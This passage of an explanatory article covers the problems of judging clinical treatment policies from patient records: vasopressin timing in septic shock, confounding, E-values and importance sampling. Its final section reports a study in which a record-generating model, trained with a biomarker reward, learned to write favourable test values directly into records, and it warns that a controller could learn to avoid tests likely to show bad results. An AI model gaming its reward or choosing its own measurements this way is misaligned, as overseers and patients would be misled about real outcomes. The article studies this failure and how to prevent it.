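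Randomised trials are less encouraging. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the study, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin found no significant fall in mortality and little improvement in kidney function. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) and considers the benefit in the new study larger than expected, "warranting caution". But most of those trials did not test the early start that the rule recommends. In the VANISH trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, and fewer patients needed kidney replacement therapy, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a more direct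 test, in which hospitals are assigned to start vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose equivalent to either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine.

### What old records can't show about a new policy

Doctors never used the vasopressin rule to treat patients, so Kalimouttou and colleagues, like Shirali and colleagues, had to estimate effects from patients whom doctors had treated using their own judgment. Such an estimate can be wrong even for survival, and estimating the effect on an unrewarded marker is harder.

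The first problem is confounding. Suppose a policy has no effect on the kidneys and the records do not show which patients have the more dangerous infection.

| Infection | Treated as the policy advises | Of these, needed kidney replacement | Treated otherwise | Of these, needed kidney replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| More dangerous | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 18 | 100 | 42 |

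Within each row the treatment makes no difference, but overall the policy seems to cut kidney replacement by more than half. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes a similar problem with vasopressin. Patients who received it at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often, which Rimawi attributes to how ill they already were rather than to the exact timing.

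Researchers can adjust for severity only as far as the records capture it. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection or on how soon doctors dealt with it. To judge how much such a gap could matter, they calculated an *E-value*, the strength that an unmeasured factor would need in order to explain the whole association. For a relative risk $R$ above 1 it is

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

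Death was common in these patients, so a standard approximation estimates the risk ratio as the square root of the odds ratio, which gives $R=1/\sqrt{0.81}\approx1.11$ and $E\approx1.46$. A factor that raised the chance of departing from the rule and the risk of death by 46% each could account for the entire benefit. Such a factor would not be unusual in intensive care. Two comparisons that should have shown no effect showed none, which is reassuring but can't rule out a factor of this size.

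The second problem is that few patients receive the treatment a new policy advises. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient $i$ a weight $\rho_i$ that compares how likely the new policy and the doctors were to make the recorded decisions:

$$\rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i\,M_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}$$

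where $M_i$ can be survival or any marker in the record. The ratios multiply, so even good agreement soon runs out. If doctors follow a fixed policy in 80% of decisions, independently each time, only 1.8% of patients follow it through 18 decisions. A thousand records then contain 18 useful ones.

Shirali and colleagues' records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, and their best policy agreed with the doctors in only 22% of decisions. On the same assumption, about two stays in a trillion would match the policy at every step. The researchers therefore gave the policy a 1% chance of choosing some other treatment, so that every record contributes a little to the estimate, but the estimate still depends mainly on the few stays with the fewest mismatches. Of the 2,362 patients in the vasopressin study who received the drug and had a recommendation for it, 338 (14%) started it in the recommended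 hour.

Evaluation methods also introduce errors. They rely on an estimate of how doctors behave, and Riachi and colleagues describe what can happen when that estimate is poor. When Cheng and colleagues evaluated a policy they had trained to order blood tests, a random policy that ordered a test 1% of the time appeared to yield more information than the doctors, who ordered more tests.

Gaps in the data affect unrewarded markers most. Kalimouttou and colleagues filled missing measurements with the last known value, a common practice. A marker that doctors rarely measure then seems stable for hours, while the patient may be getting worse. Riachi and colleagues warn that a controller that also decides which tests to order could learn to avoid those likely to show bad results.

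Training a simulator on the records does not remove the confounding. In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) built a model that continues a patient's record one entry at a time. They inserted different drugs into the same patient's history and compared the continuations. The model predicted higher glucose after insulin than after the alternative, because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high. Four of ten such comparisons gave an effect in the wrong direction. A controller trained on this simulator could learn to lower blood sugar by withholding insulin.

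### A model that wrote its own test results

Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to improve an earlier version of the model, which they had trained on a private register of about 61,000 people with diabetes. Each entry in a record is a *token*, such as a drug or a laboratory result in one of five bands from low to high. The model already favoured the right drug in all three comparisons they tested. They then trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones, using a reward for favourable biomarker results.

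| Comparison with a sulphonylurea, an older diabetes drug | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 receptor agonist | 0.98 (correct) | 2.03 (wrong) |
| Insulin | 0.92 (correct) | not reported (wrong) |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 0.96 (correct) | not reported (wrong) |

The model had learned to write low biomarker values directly into the records of treated patients, and all three correct associations disappeared. These figures come from the best of four training runs. The original associations were weak, with odds ratios close to 1, so a small change was enough to erase them. The reversal for GLP-1 drugs was much larger. It is also puzzling, because favourable values in the treated group should have made the drug look better. The model may have written even more favourable values into the records of patients on the comparison drug, but Sainsbury and colleagues give no counts.

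A controller attached to a body can lower a reading only by changing something in the body or disturbing the sensor. An insulin pump, for example, sets a dose, and the patient's physiology determines the next glucose reading. The change in the body may leave the illness untouched, but it still passes through tissues that affect other markers, which is why joint suppression is possible. The record generator, in contrast, outputs both the drug and the test result. Only the associations it learned from real patients link a low glucose token to a lower risk of heart attack, and the reward did not favor keeping those associations.

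The closer medical parallel is a controller that can influence its own measurements, for instance by causing electrical artefacts or choosing which blood tests to run. The experiment also matters to anyone who trains a controller inside a learned simulator, if training can change the simulator as well as the policy.

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the failure to using the same biomarkers for the reward and the evaluation. They propose rewarding changes in biomarkers but judging the model on unrewarded diagnoses such as heart attack, stroke and death, which their newer versions can also generate. If those outcomes improved along with the biomarkers, the model would at least have kept the link between them in its records, though that link would still partly reflect the doctors' reasons for choosing each drug.
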